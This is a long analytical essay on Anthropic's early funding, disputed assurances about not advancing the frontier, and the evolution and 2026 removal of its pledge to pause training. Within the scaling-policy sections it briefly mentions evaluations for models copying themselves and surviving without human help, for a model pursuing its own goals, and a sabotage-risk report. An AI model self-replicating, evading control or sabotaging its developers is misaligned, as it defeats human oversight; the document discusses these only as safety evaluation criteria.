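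Some people think the Responsible Scaling Policy was enough notice that Anthropic no longer meant to hold back for reasons other than inadequate safeguards. The policy made the speed of Anthropic's scaling depend on its safeguards, so a careful reader could have worked this out. Gwern said afterwards that he should have read it more carefully. But a company can limit itself in two ways at once, so if Anthropic was withdrawing its earlier assurance, it needed to mention it. Otherwise, a reader who already believed in that assurance would have had no reason to think the new policy replaced it. One such reader said she had understood the policy to mean that Anthropic would scale responsibly, if it scaled at all, while staying at or behind the frontier.

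### Would a second strong lab slow the leader?

*Anthropic AI made the right call* defends the release of Claude 3 Opus by its consequences. If only OpenAI has the best version of a world-changing technology, it can charge high prices in a very large market, and investors will pay a lot for a share of the profits. If several labs have comparable models, investors do not know which will win and expect competition to keep prices down. The post therefore compares a world in which investors give OpenAI X billion dollars with one in which they give X/3 billion dollars to OpenAI and Anthropic. If that means X/3 billion each, OpenAI gets a third of what it would otherwise get, and the two labs together get two thirds.

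The argument assumes that investors treat the labs as rivals for a limited amount of money, and that the total shrinks as expected profits fall. Neither assumption is obvious, because a strong competitor can also force the leader to raise more and spend it faster, and it gives investors who missed the first lab another one to invest in. One reader of the LessWrong discussion doubted that Anthropic's fundraising had made OpenAI's meaningfully harder. A defender of Anthropic then conceded that most of the money would not otherwise have gone to OpenAI. He expected that the venture capital would have gone to some other start-up less interested in safety, and that Google would have spent its share on its own AI research. He still thought it good to divert money from Google, but said he could change his mind if he knew more about how Google allocates its money.

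Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem to have been dividing a fixed sum of money. OpenAI was worth $852 billion by the time of the Musk trial, and Anthropic raised $81 billion in one day in November 2026. OpenAI might have raised even more without Anthropic, though nobody can know. But it would be hard to argue that Anthropic left OpenAI short of capital, or that having a close competitor gave OpenAI a reason to slow down.

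The post's author also considered the objection that more labs make it harder to agree on a pause. He dismissed it because no such agreement was likely, so any pause would have to come from governments. That was reasonable in 2024. In 2026, however, Amodei argued for slowing down the frontier, which is harder for several equal labs to arrange than for a single leader that could slow down without losing its lead.

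Even if the defence were sound, it would not settle whether Anthropic broke a promise, since an act can have good results and still break one. Readers of the post cited a poll in Anthropic's favour, in which most voters thought that releasing Claude 3 had not increased the risk from AI. One reader pointed out that the poll had not asked whether Anthropic had behaved well. He thought the effect on risk was unclear, but that breaking a commitment about releases would be one of the most important things to judge the company on.

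### What Anthropic has said since

The nearest thing to a direct answer dates from June 2024, when a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported asking Anthropic whether any policy kept it from releasing models well ahead of everyone else's. The company told him that it had no such policy and that it thought Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead when it came out. If he reported the reply correctly, it establishes Anthropic's position from then on and undercuts the defence that Opus had merely caught up. But Anthropic was answering one person's question about its policy at the time, and he did not say whether it had ever had a different one.

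When somebody raised Moskovitz's belief at a social event, a few Anthropic employees said that holding back had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been one of the company's "de facto strategic priorities at the time". This supports the idea that the plan changed. The person who described the conversation later regretted that everyone, including him, had treated the matter as a curiosity and moved on. He argued that even careless wording is serious when a chief executive is raising huge sums to build something dangerous and is speaking to a major backer.

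As of December 2026, Amodei does not appear to have said publicly what he told Moskovitz or Gwern. On a podcast that February, he discussed the decision to hold back the first Claude and presented it as proof of Anthropic's good faith, but he did not explain why the same fear of an arms race had not applied to Claude 3. In his second essay on pacing the frontier, he admitted that being ahead accelerates the field, but he was discussing the strategy's drawbacks, not any earlier promise to avoid them.

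On the available evidence, Anthropic did not break a published commitment. Amodei very probably gave at least two people the impression that the company would not release a model well ahead of its rivals', and by mid-2024 Anthropic believed that it had released one. Nobody has produced an email, contract or recording showing whether he phrased this as a promise. Even if somebody did, people could still argue over the word "meaningfully".

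It is also unclear how much anyone gave up because of what Amodei said. Moskovitz invested in 2021, but the date of their conversation is not public. If they spoke after he invested, the assurance can't have been a reason he did so, though it may have affected how he used his influence later. Gwern's case is clearer. He had reportedly been sharing research ideas with Anthropic, and when a reader asked whether the release of Claude 3 changed that, he said he would probably stop for a while. Engineers who joined because they thought Anthropic was not racing gave up other jobs, but nobody has counted how many engineers did this.

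Anthropic must have known by March 2024 that people believed it had promised not to push the frontier, because its own employwere arguing about it publicly on a forum that many of its recruits read. Whatever Amodei meant in 2022, the company could have published a plain statement of its old and new policies at any time since that argument, but it has left the explanation to employees in comment threads.

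## Anthropic's first investors: Tallinn, Moskovitz and FTX

Anthropic raised $704 million in its first two funding rounds, most of it from investors with ties to effective altruism. They hoped to make AI safer by backing a lab that took the risks seriously. Jaan Tallinn, who led the first round, also thought his money would not speed up AI, because somebody else would have invested if he had not.

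### The first two rounds

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million, which the company announced in May 2021. MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021) lists the other investors as James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (a nonprofit now called Polaris Ventures) and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Dario Amodei said at the time that Anthropic expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term".

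Sources disagree about what the company was worth. NDTV Profit cites a valuation of $461 million from the data firm PitchBook, while *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), in Estonia's main business newspaper, Äripäev, gives $623 million. On these figures, the first investors bought between 17 and 27 per cent of Anthropic.

Reports also differ on whether Moskovitz invested personally. The better evidence suggests he did, although NDTV Profit reports that he invested through Open Philanthropy. MergerLinks lists him, but not Open Philanthropy, as an investor. He has said that "Cari and I invested in Anthropic", and the couple later gave the stake away, which they could do only if they owned it. The confusion is understandable because they supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. One critic has written that Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest, which would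 have been a serious conflict of interest because Karnofsky's wife was Anthropic's president. Neither man appears to have confirmed the claim.

The second round, in 2022, was much larger, raising $580 million at a valuation of $3 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. It was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and then one of effective altruism's biggest donors. FTX bought about $500 million of non-voting shares, or 86 per cent of the round, which gave it roughly a sixth of the company.

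An EA Forum page on Anthropic names the other investors in that round as Tallinn, McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. Ellison and Singh were two of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues, so his circle may have supplied even more than 86 per cent of the round. FTX provided about 71 per cent of the money across the two rounds. Tallinn is much better known than FTX as an early backer of Anthropic, but he provided at most 9 per cent if Forbes's estimate of his spending is right.

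FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing its customers' money. FTX's bankruptcy managers sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for a total of about $1.3 billion, a good return on the $500 million FTX had paid. By a rough calculation, the shares would have been worth at least $20 billion at the offer price in November 2026. Forbes estimates that Tallinn's shares were worth 260 times their cost at that price. Anthropic's valuation rose at most 6.5-fold between the first round and FTX's, from $461 million to $3 billion, so FTX paid at most 6.5 times as much per share as the first investors did. Even if Tallinn bought all his shares in the cheaper first round, FTX's shares would have been worth at least 40 times their cost.

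### Tallinn's case for investing

Tallinn had met Amodei through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to a 2023 interview, Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he offered to fund safety research at OpenAI while Amodei worked there, but in the end did not fund it. When he heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he got in touch at once. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* reports instead that Anthropic's founders approached him. Who made contact first matters a little, because an investor who seeks out a new lab looks less like a reluctant substitute for another investor.

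He believes that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so if he refused to invest, someone else would, and the lab would grow at about the same speed. By investing, he argues, he gives the lab a shareholder who worries about the risks without increasing the amount it raises. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care".

This argument works only if another investor is ready to provide the money. Tallinn seems to have understood this. Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna* reports that he asked Amodei to look for offers from venture capital firms before he invested. He wanted to take another investor's place without adding resources that would speed up AI. It was a sensible precaution, and few donors or investors in this field seem to have taken one like it, but no public account gives the result. Tallinn's case would be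 strong if a firm had offered the full $124 million, but the precaution would have been worthless if Amodei had found no offers and Tallinn had invested anyway.

CzechCrunch quotes Tallinn telling Äripäev that he invested in AI companies so that he could be around and talk to people, as he had done at DeepMind. A shareholder may also learn of a company's plans early enough to object.

The last part of the argument concerns his policy for the returns, which he described in an online discussion as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He pointed out that he can give more when he is richer, and that his giving is more needed if AI progresses faster. AI shares should gain most when AI advances quickly, so they would give him the most money when he thinks safety work needs it most. Shares in a supermarket chain with the same average return would not do this.

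He may not have been thinking much about returns in 2021, though. NDTV Profit relays a CNBC report that he did not expect Anthropic to be profitable, based on people familiar with the investment. If that is right, he invested mainly to displace other investors' money and to influence the company, and those two aims conflict. The more easily Anthropic could have replaced his money, the less it accelerated AI, but the less reason Anthropic had to do what he asked.

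The founders might have listened to him anyway if they preferred investors who shared their worries. Tallinn thinks they did, and that they did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to play a big part in the company's early strategy. That would explain why they valued his money more even if they could have raised the same sum elsewhere. But his influence would then depend on the founders' good intentions, and would offer little protection if those changed.

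### "Plan A failed"

Tallinn had doubts from the start. He told Semafor that it was "great to have this safety-focused thing" but that "this is proliferation", because another lab would add to the competition and so could speed up AI.

By the spring of 2023, Tallinn thought his strategy had failed. The Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, had published an open letter asking labs to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. Anthropic did not sign it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, said it had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed", and complained of a "dissonance" between companies' private concern and their public reluctance to act on it.

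A lab's refusal to sign a letter is weak evidence that its investor has no influence. Tallinn has since explained that the organisers proposed six months partly to make it obvious that no pause was feasible without governments, so the labs had some reason to treat the letter as a gesture. But his judgement rested on more than the letter. He thought even conscientious companies were now moving too fast to keep AI under control, and wanted governments to cap the computing power labs could use to train new models. He still considered Anthropic much more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but was not sure that anyone should be doing its work.

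The attempt to steer companies from inside had failed, but he did not conclude that he had been wrong to invest. His later defence of the investment hardly mentions influence. It relies on the claims that Anthropic would have found the money anyway and that he can spend his gains on safety, and neither claim requires the company to listen to him.

In an interview for the podcast Manifold in late April 2026, Tallinn said that as Anthropic and its board had grown, each individual stakeholder had "less and less voice". He also said that events moved so fast that he found them hard to follow from Estonia. He called Anthropic's delay in releasing a powerful model called Mythos the first serious counterexample to his belief that companies would not regulate themselves. Asked whether he had helped persuade the company to wait, he said not directly.

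Tallinn also said that he can't make a company do something it doesn't want to do. That is true in 2026, when he holds about 1 per cent of Anthropic, but it was less true in 2021, when he led the first funding round. The lead investor normally negotiates the terms, and a company is easiest to bind when it has no money. Tallinn could have asked for a written limit on what Anthropic would train or release, but there is no public evidence that he did.

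In the same interview, Tallinn explained why one company cannot slow the race by itself. Demis Hassabis had hoped that DeepMind would build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the lead to make AI safer. Tallinn said this no longer worked once Anthropic, xAI and others had followed OpenAI and all were roughly level. By that account, Anthropic, which Tallinn helped to start, made it harder for DeepMind, which he had backed earlier, to slow down. His only defence is that Anthropic would have started without him.

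### What if everyone reasoned this way?

Critics often ask Tallinn why he invests in a technology he fears. He says they usually imply, wrongly, that AI would not happen without his money, or would happen much more slowly. But he has accepted that it is fair to ask what would happen if everyone in his position reasoned the same way.

Tallinn and Moskovitz were both worried about AI, and in Anthropic's first round each could tell himself that the other would invest. An invented example with a roughly similar structure shows the problem with this reasoning. Suppose that a new lab needs $80 million, and that three investors who fear AI have $40 million each. Each can truthfully say that the lab would open without him, because the other two could pay for it. All three therefore feel free to invest, though the lab would not open if they all refused.

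Tallinn made the point using functional decision theory, under which people should choose as if they were also deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. He cited Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for work on cryptography and decision theory, who had recently written that he had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Tallinn added that his own policy correlated with Moskovitz's and the Future of Life Institute's, so he was not deciding only for himself.

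Dai replied that he had not been using FDT. He was too confused about how it applied to humans, and suspected that very few people's decisions were linked closely enough for it to matter. He had declined because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans and views on safety, or to take part in something he thought made a catastrophe more likely. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Another participant argued that even if Tallinn refused to invest because of FDT, he would influence only others who also believed in it.

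Dai's ordinary reasons are harder to answer than the one Tallinn had conceded, because they apply even if Tallinn's money made no difference to Anthropic's budget. If a venture capital firm had supplied the $124 million instead, Anthropic would have had the same cash but not Tallinn's endorsement, and could not have told recruits that one of the best-known funders of AI safety had invested.

Tallinn agreed that the signal mattered. He said it had given him pause, and that he had discussed it at the time with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He conceded that investors like him might have helped Anthropic's early recruiting, though he was not sure they had. But he did not think the world would obviously have been better if he had declined to invest.

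One of Tallinn's critics thought that he, Moskovitz and the wider community should have agreed not to help another AGI company get started. The critic accepted that they would have given up their influence on Anthropic and any profit from it. Tallinn answered that the founders would "certainly" have raised an equivalent sum, perhaps at a better valuation. If so, the main effect of even a joint refusal would have been to put venture capitalists in charge from the beginning.

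The same critic made a more modest suggestion, that Tallinn publish his concerns about a company before he invests, so that engineers thinking of joining could read them and outsiders could later hold the executives to account. Tallinn replied that outside AI, he could hardly remember having such concerns about a start-up. That does not answer the suggestion, because he does have them about AI companies. If he had published in 2021 what he told Semafor two years later about proliferation, readers could not have taken his investment in Anthropic as a simple endorsement.

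### Moskovitz and his unease

Moskovitz said much less publicly about his investment until Anthropic's IPO. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times article published on 19 November 2026, the day the shares began trading. Moskovitz told the newspaper that he and Cari Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing." He added that AI was moving too fast, and that Anthropic and every other frontier lab "should slow down and stop racing."

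This fits his reported belief that Amodei had told him Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier. But he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise, and he asked every frontier lab to slow down. He does not appear to have tried to delay the listing, although it gave Anthropic another $81 billion to spend on the race he had criticized.

According to the newspaper, Moskovitz had served as a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. Observers normally hear what the directors hear, so he probably knew more about the company than any outside critic. They can also speak up, but it is unclear whether he changed anyone's mind or when he held the role. His public statement suggests he did not get the pace he wanted.

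In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their whole stake to a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling it. The stake would have been worth billions of dollars by the time of the listing. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Few investors give up so much money to avoid a conflict of interest, and the transfer made it hard to accuse Moskovitz of praising Anthropic to enrich himself.

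The gift does not remove every conflict of interest. He is the largest funder of nonprofits working on AI safety. If the recipient uses its shares to pay for such work, those nonprofits could lose money when Anthropic's share price falls, including when it falls because the company slows down. Until the recipient is publicly named, outsiders cannot judge how serious this conflict is or find out who now votes the shares.

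### Votes and board seats

Tallinn refused a seat on Anthropic's board. He explained on Manifold that he saw it as a conflict of interest that would interfere with his work with groups such as the Future of Life Institute. A director has a legal duty to the company, so Tallinn might have found it awkward to call for a pause while on the board. Instead, he argued for giving the seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who worked at Open Philanthropy. Tallinn told Semafor that he had wanted "a good representative" of his worries. Muehlhauser held the seat until 2024.

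Muehlhauser's board seat was probably the most valuable thing the early investors obtained. A director can vote on budgets and on who runs the company, and Muehlhauser knew the arguments about AI risk as well as almost anyone. But no public account credits him with changing a decision, and the board did not stop Anthropic from releasing Claude 3 Opus. Karnofsky, Muehlhauser's superior at Open Philanthropy, had earlier been a director of OpenAI, and there is equally little public evidence that he influenced its decisions.

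Tallinn may have kept some access of his own through a permanent observer's seat. His interviewer on Manifold suggested that he had one, based on information from an AI system, and Tallinn neither confirmed nor corrected this.

FTX was the largest early investor, but its shares carried no votes, so it had much less influence than its share of the money would suggest. This turned out to be lucky for Anthropic, because when FTX failed, its bankruptcy managers had to sell the shares to whoever paid well. If the shares had carried votes, the managers could have sold a sixth of the votes to a buyer who wanted Anthropic to move faster.

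By the spring of 2026, the only investor on the board was Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, according to Forbes. Spark first invested in 2023, after both early rounds. None of the safety-minded investors had a seat, though they had invested earlier and taken more of the risk.

After the listing, no ordinary shareholder has much power. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that a company belonging to the seven founders holds a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and everyone else shares the remaining 49.9 per cent. A separate trust, which Anthropic set up to represent interests beyond profit, elects most of the directors. If Forbes is right that Tallinn owns 1.15 per cent of the company, and his shares carry the usual votes, he controls about 0.6 per cent of the total vote, though he has about three quarters as many shares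 as each founder.

### Would others have paid?

Tallinn's claim that Anthropic could have raised the same money elsewhere in 2021 has some support. Investors were putting large sums into technology that year. Amodei's team had built GPT-3, and according to Tallinn, venture capitalists funded several other companies founded by former OpenAI staff. Anthropic could also attract wealthy people from outside the AI-safety movement, such as Schmidt, who invested in the round.

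But venture capital firms seem to have had little interest in Anthropic. Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic's Cap Table* reports that they turned it down for years because they disliked its unusual structure and thought it cared too much about safety and too little about selling products. 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), a podcast with one of the company's first backers, is promoted with the claim that 21 of 22 venture capital firms said no, though the refusals may not all date from the first round. One willing firm could have replaced Tallinn's money, but perhaps not the entire $124 million.

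The two sides are easier to reconcile if investors objected to Anthropic's plan more than to its founders. A team with that record could probably have raised $124 million by promising products sooner and giving investors more control. In that case, Anthropic would have existed without Tallinn, Moskovitz and the others, but their money let it start as a research company with few commercial obligations. That may even have slowed it down at first, since investors who wanted a quick return would probably have disliked its decision to hold back the first Claude.

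Tallinn's displacement argument is fairly plausible for the first round, though he is too confident in saying "certainly". The argument is also incomplete, because a venture capitalist whose place he took could still invest the money elsewhere. Business Standard notes that several firms were more interested in OpenAI than in Anthropic even in 2023.

The argument looks much weaker for the second round. No other investor is known to have offered anything like FTX's $500 million in 2022, and the round's other investors put in about $80 million in total. The next comparable sums came in 2023, when Google invested $300 million and Spark led a round of $450 million. By then ChatGPT had made investors much more interested in language models. Even so, Razavi had to write two long memos to persuade her partners at Spark, who had never made a bigger investment.

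Without FTX, Anthropic would probably have had to spend a year with much less money or sell a stake to a large technology company sooner. A large company might well have invested, but Anthropic would have been bargaining before ChatGPT came out, with no product on sale and far less fame than it had a year later. The FTX money probably put Anthropic several months, and perhaps as much as a year, ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The frontier advanced by less than that, because OpenAI was ahead until at least 2024. FTX's investment was still the one most likely to have accelerated AI, and it gave FTX no votes.

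Tallinn also invested in the second round. His share was small enough for others to replace, but he was helping to complete a round that depended on another investor with ties to effective altruism. This is the situation his critics describe, where each investor's contribution looks harmless on its own but the contributions together are hard to replace.

From 2023 the early backers' money hardly mattered. According to Business Standard, Menlo Ventures led a round of more than $750 million late that year, and Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested repeatedly. Anthropic then raised rounds of $13 billion in late 2025 and $65 billion in May 2026. By then, a safety-minded investor would have changed nothing by staying out. Newcomer reports that Anthropic kept each venture capital firm's stake below 2 per cent so that no single investor would have too much control. This limited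 the influence of investors who did not care about safety, as Tallinn had wanted, but the founders could do it because so many investors now wanted to buy.

### What the early shares are worth

Tallinn has never published the size of his stake. He told Äripäev in 2025 only that later rounds had diluted it considerably. Forbes estimated in November 2026 that he had paid about $60 million over the two rounds, through his investment company Metaplanet, and still owned 1.15 per cent of Anthropic after its last private round. The table is based on these estimates, as reported by CzechCrunch and Ámbito. The figure for the first day's close is scaled from the value at the offer price.

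| Date | Price or valuation | Estimated value of Tallinn's stake | Multiple of what he paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, last private round | $965 billion for the company | $11.1 billion | 185 |
| November 2026, offer price | $83 a share | $15.6 billion | 260 |
| 19 November 2026, first trades | $111.50 a share | $21 billion | 350 |
| 19 November 2026, close | $97.17 a share | about $18.3 billion | about 300 |

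The shares fell below the offer price on 24 November, which would put his stake under $15.6 billion again.

These gains make the last part of his argument much stronger than it seemed in 2021. Tallinn told Manifold that the world almost certainly spends less than $1 billion a year on AI safety. At the offer price, his stake alone could fund more than 15 years of spending at that rate.

Tallinn cannot spend the money yet. Anthropic barred some shareholders with more than 0.5 per cent of the company from selling for up to a year, according to Ámbito, and CzechCrunch reports that the restrictions cover him. Before the listing, he conceded that his policy of investing and then giving away the proceeds "does not work too well" if powerful AI arrives very soon, because he can't quickly turn shares in a private company into grants. In April 2026 he thought powerful AI was probably years away, not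 decades.

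## Anthropic's pledge to pause training and its removal in 2026

Tallinn does not seem to have asked for a written limit on what Anthropic would train, but the company published its own in September 2023, when it pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to pause training under certain conditions. It removed that pledge in February 2026, apparently without ever having had to pause under it.

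### How the pause would have worked

The policy covered only catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023). It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for models that obviously posed no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but did not yet seem to add much to the risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it completed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic put off defining ASL-4 and higher levels.

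At each level, Anthropic needed containment measures before it trained a model and deployment measures before anyone used it, including its own staff. For ASL-3, the containment measures were mainly protections against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The deployment measures required leading experts to try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from the model.

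Anthropic's central promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the next level. Anthropic defined scaling as raising a model's capabilities by any method, so it could not escape this commitment by using better algorithms instead of more computing power.

The pledge depended on Anthropic noticing danger in time, so the company undertook to test its models every three months and whenever their "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would flag a model at one-sixth of the dangerous level. For example, if the danger started at 60 units, the tests should flag a model at 10. A model tested at just under 10 would not be flagged, but it would be tested again by just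 under 40, which is still below 60.

If a test indicated that a model was close to the next level and that level's containment measures were not ready, Anthropic had to pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company could write a better test, update the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to the next level, training could not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

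Anthropic's pledge to pause training was far more precise than OpenAI's promise to stop competing, and people could tell in advance what would count as breaking it. Its main weakness was that Anthropic wrote the tests, ran them and judged the results, and nobody outside the company could order a pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, described the policy as a set of protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting" and said the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

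### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic replaced the policy in October 2024. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but it loosened the testing rules. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, the company doubled the testing interval to six months and dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could yet measure such a margin with confidence. A model that could copy itself would no longer move automatically to ASL-3. The revision also strengthened the policy in one respect, by adding a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research.

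At the same time, Anthropic admitted to several lapses under the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. Some tests also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. They were small, and outsiders might never have learned of them if Anthropic had not disclosed them.

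Anthropic's widening of the exceptions mattered more. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces this change. In 2023 Anthropic could imagine loosening its rules substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only if AI would help to stop that state. In October 2024 it added a much broader exception in a footnote, saying it might lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

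Anthropic revised the policy twice more before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In March it added thresholds for capabilities beyond ASL-3, but dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new level before building models of the level below, explaining that capabilities did not emerge in neat groups. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The old standard required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that terrorists were more likely to get help by tricking a model into answering than by stealing its weights, and that few employees could steal them.

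Anthropic's reasons for changing its ASL-3 security standard were plausible, but the timing was awkward. Holden Karnofsky, the former OpenAI director, had joined Anthropic full-time that January to work mainly on the policy. He has since written that some people had expected ASL-3 security to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, and that this would have been unrealistic in the time available. If those people had read the older text correctly, Anthropic could not have met its original standard in May 2025 and would have had to delay or pause.

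### Did Anthropic ever have to pause?

There is no public evidence that Anthropic paused training under the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, says that a situation in which one developer pauses for safety while others move ahead "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer make a good case that the model was safe without them. Because the safeguards were ready, its pledge did not require it to pause training.

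The next thresholds would have been much harder to deal with. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first of its two thresholds for AI research, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped the threshold.

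Karnofsky has said that under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or pause alone, at great cost. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgments, but outsiders cannot check his view, and he had a personal stake in the company's success because he worked there and was married to its president.

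### What replaced the duty

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It would keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did. For more dangerous capabilities, it recommended that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its models would not cause a catastrophe, but it did not promise to meet that standard if others did not.

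Anthropic kept a duty to delay in two situations involving a "highly capable" model, which at first meant one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make the strong argument or no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Second, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the strong argument, it must delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

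The table supposes that Anthropic has a highly capable model but lacks strong safeguards for it.

| Situation | September 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | Pause | Pause | Delay for as long as the lead is significant |
| Rivals are close, and all have strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| Rivals are close, and at least one lacks strong safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards | No duty to delay |

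The last situation is the most likely, since several labs are now close together and may not all be careful. Anthropic also has no duty to delay if it can't tell how careful they are, because the 2026 policy requires strong evidence. And a reckless company could end Anthropic's delay just by catching up. The remaining duty is therefore much weaker than it first looks. Karnofsky himself regards these commitments mainly as signals of intent and thinks their benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small.

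Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for the change. It sets public goals for security, alignment and other work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress, though it says the goals are "not hard commitments". By April 2026 it had met two of them. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic needs approval from its board and from the trust that elects most of its directors if it thinks AI systems like its own pose a high risk and wants to go ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks anyway.

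The reports make it easier to judge Anthropic's decisions, particularly about models it has not released. But Anthropic writes them and decides what to leave out of the public version. At first, it needed an outside review only if a report covered a highly capable model and omitted so much that readers could not judge the conclusions.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it added that it might pause even when the policy did not require it to, and it now says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer. The company may therefore delay, as it announced it would do in November 2026, but it is not obliged to. A second April revision gave the trust the power to demand an outside review. In May the company redefined its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. In July it began to require that at least 200 employees see the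 complete Risk Reports, which all staff with regular clearance could see before. The July version, 3.4, appears to be the latest.

The July revision also changed what counts as a highly capable model. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In Anthropic's example, if better algorithms and more computing power normally make AI development nine times more effective each year, doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one and make it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective.

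Anthropic specified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles kept overall progress steady. This exclusion makes sense for detecting a runaway process. But the remaining duties to delay apply only above the threshold, so a lab whose models already do much of its research might still not have to delay.

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

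When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said it had hoped to use its thresholds to persuade others of the danger. When a model reached one, Anthropic would apply the safeguards and show the evidence to governments and rivals, who might then apply safeguards too. The evidence turned out to be too ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not show that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that it was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Meanwhile, governments had become more interested in competition and economic growth than in safety.

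Anthropic also argued that a careful company that stopped alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, similarly argued that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. This may well be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic already had well-funded rivals and told readers that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own.

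Its last reason was that no company could meet the highest standards alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that the strictest of its five security levels was "currently not possible". The example does not quite fit, because the next security standard in Anthropic's old policy corresponded to RAND's fourth level, according to Williams and Freund. The new policy makes that level a recommendation too. Karnofsky makes the argument better. He writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves by then without a pause that might last years.

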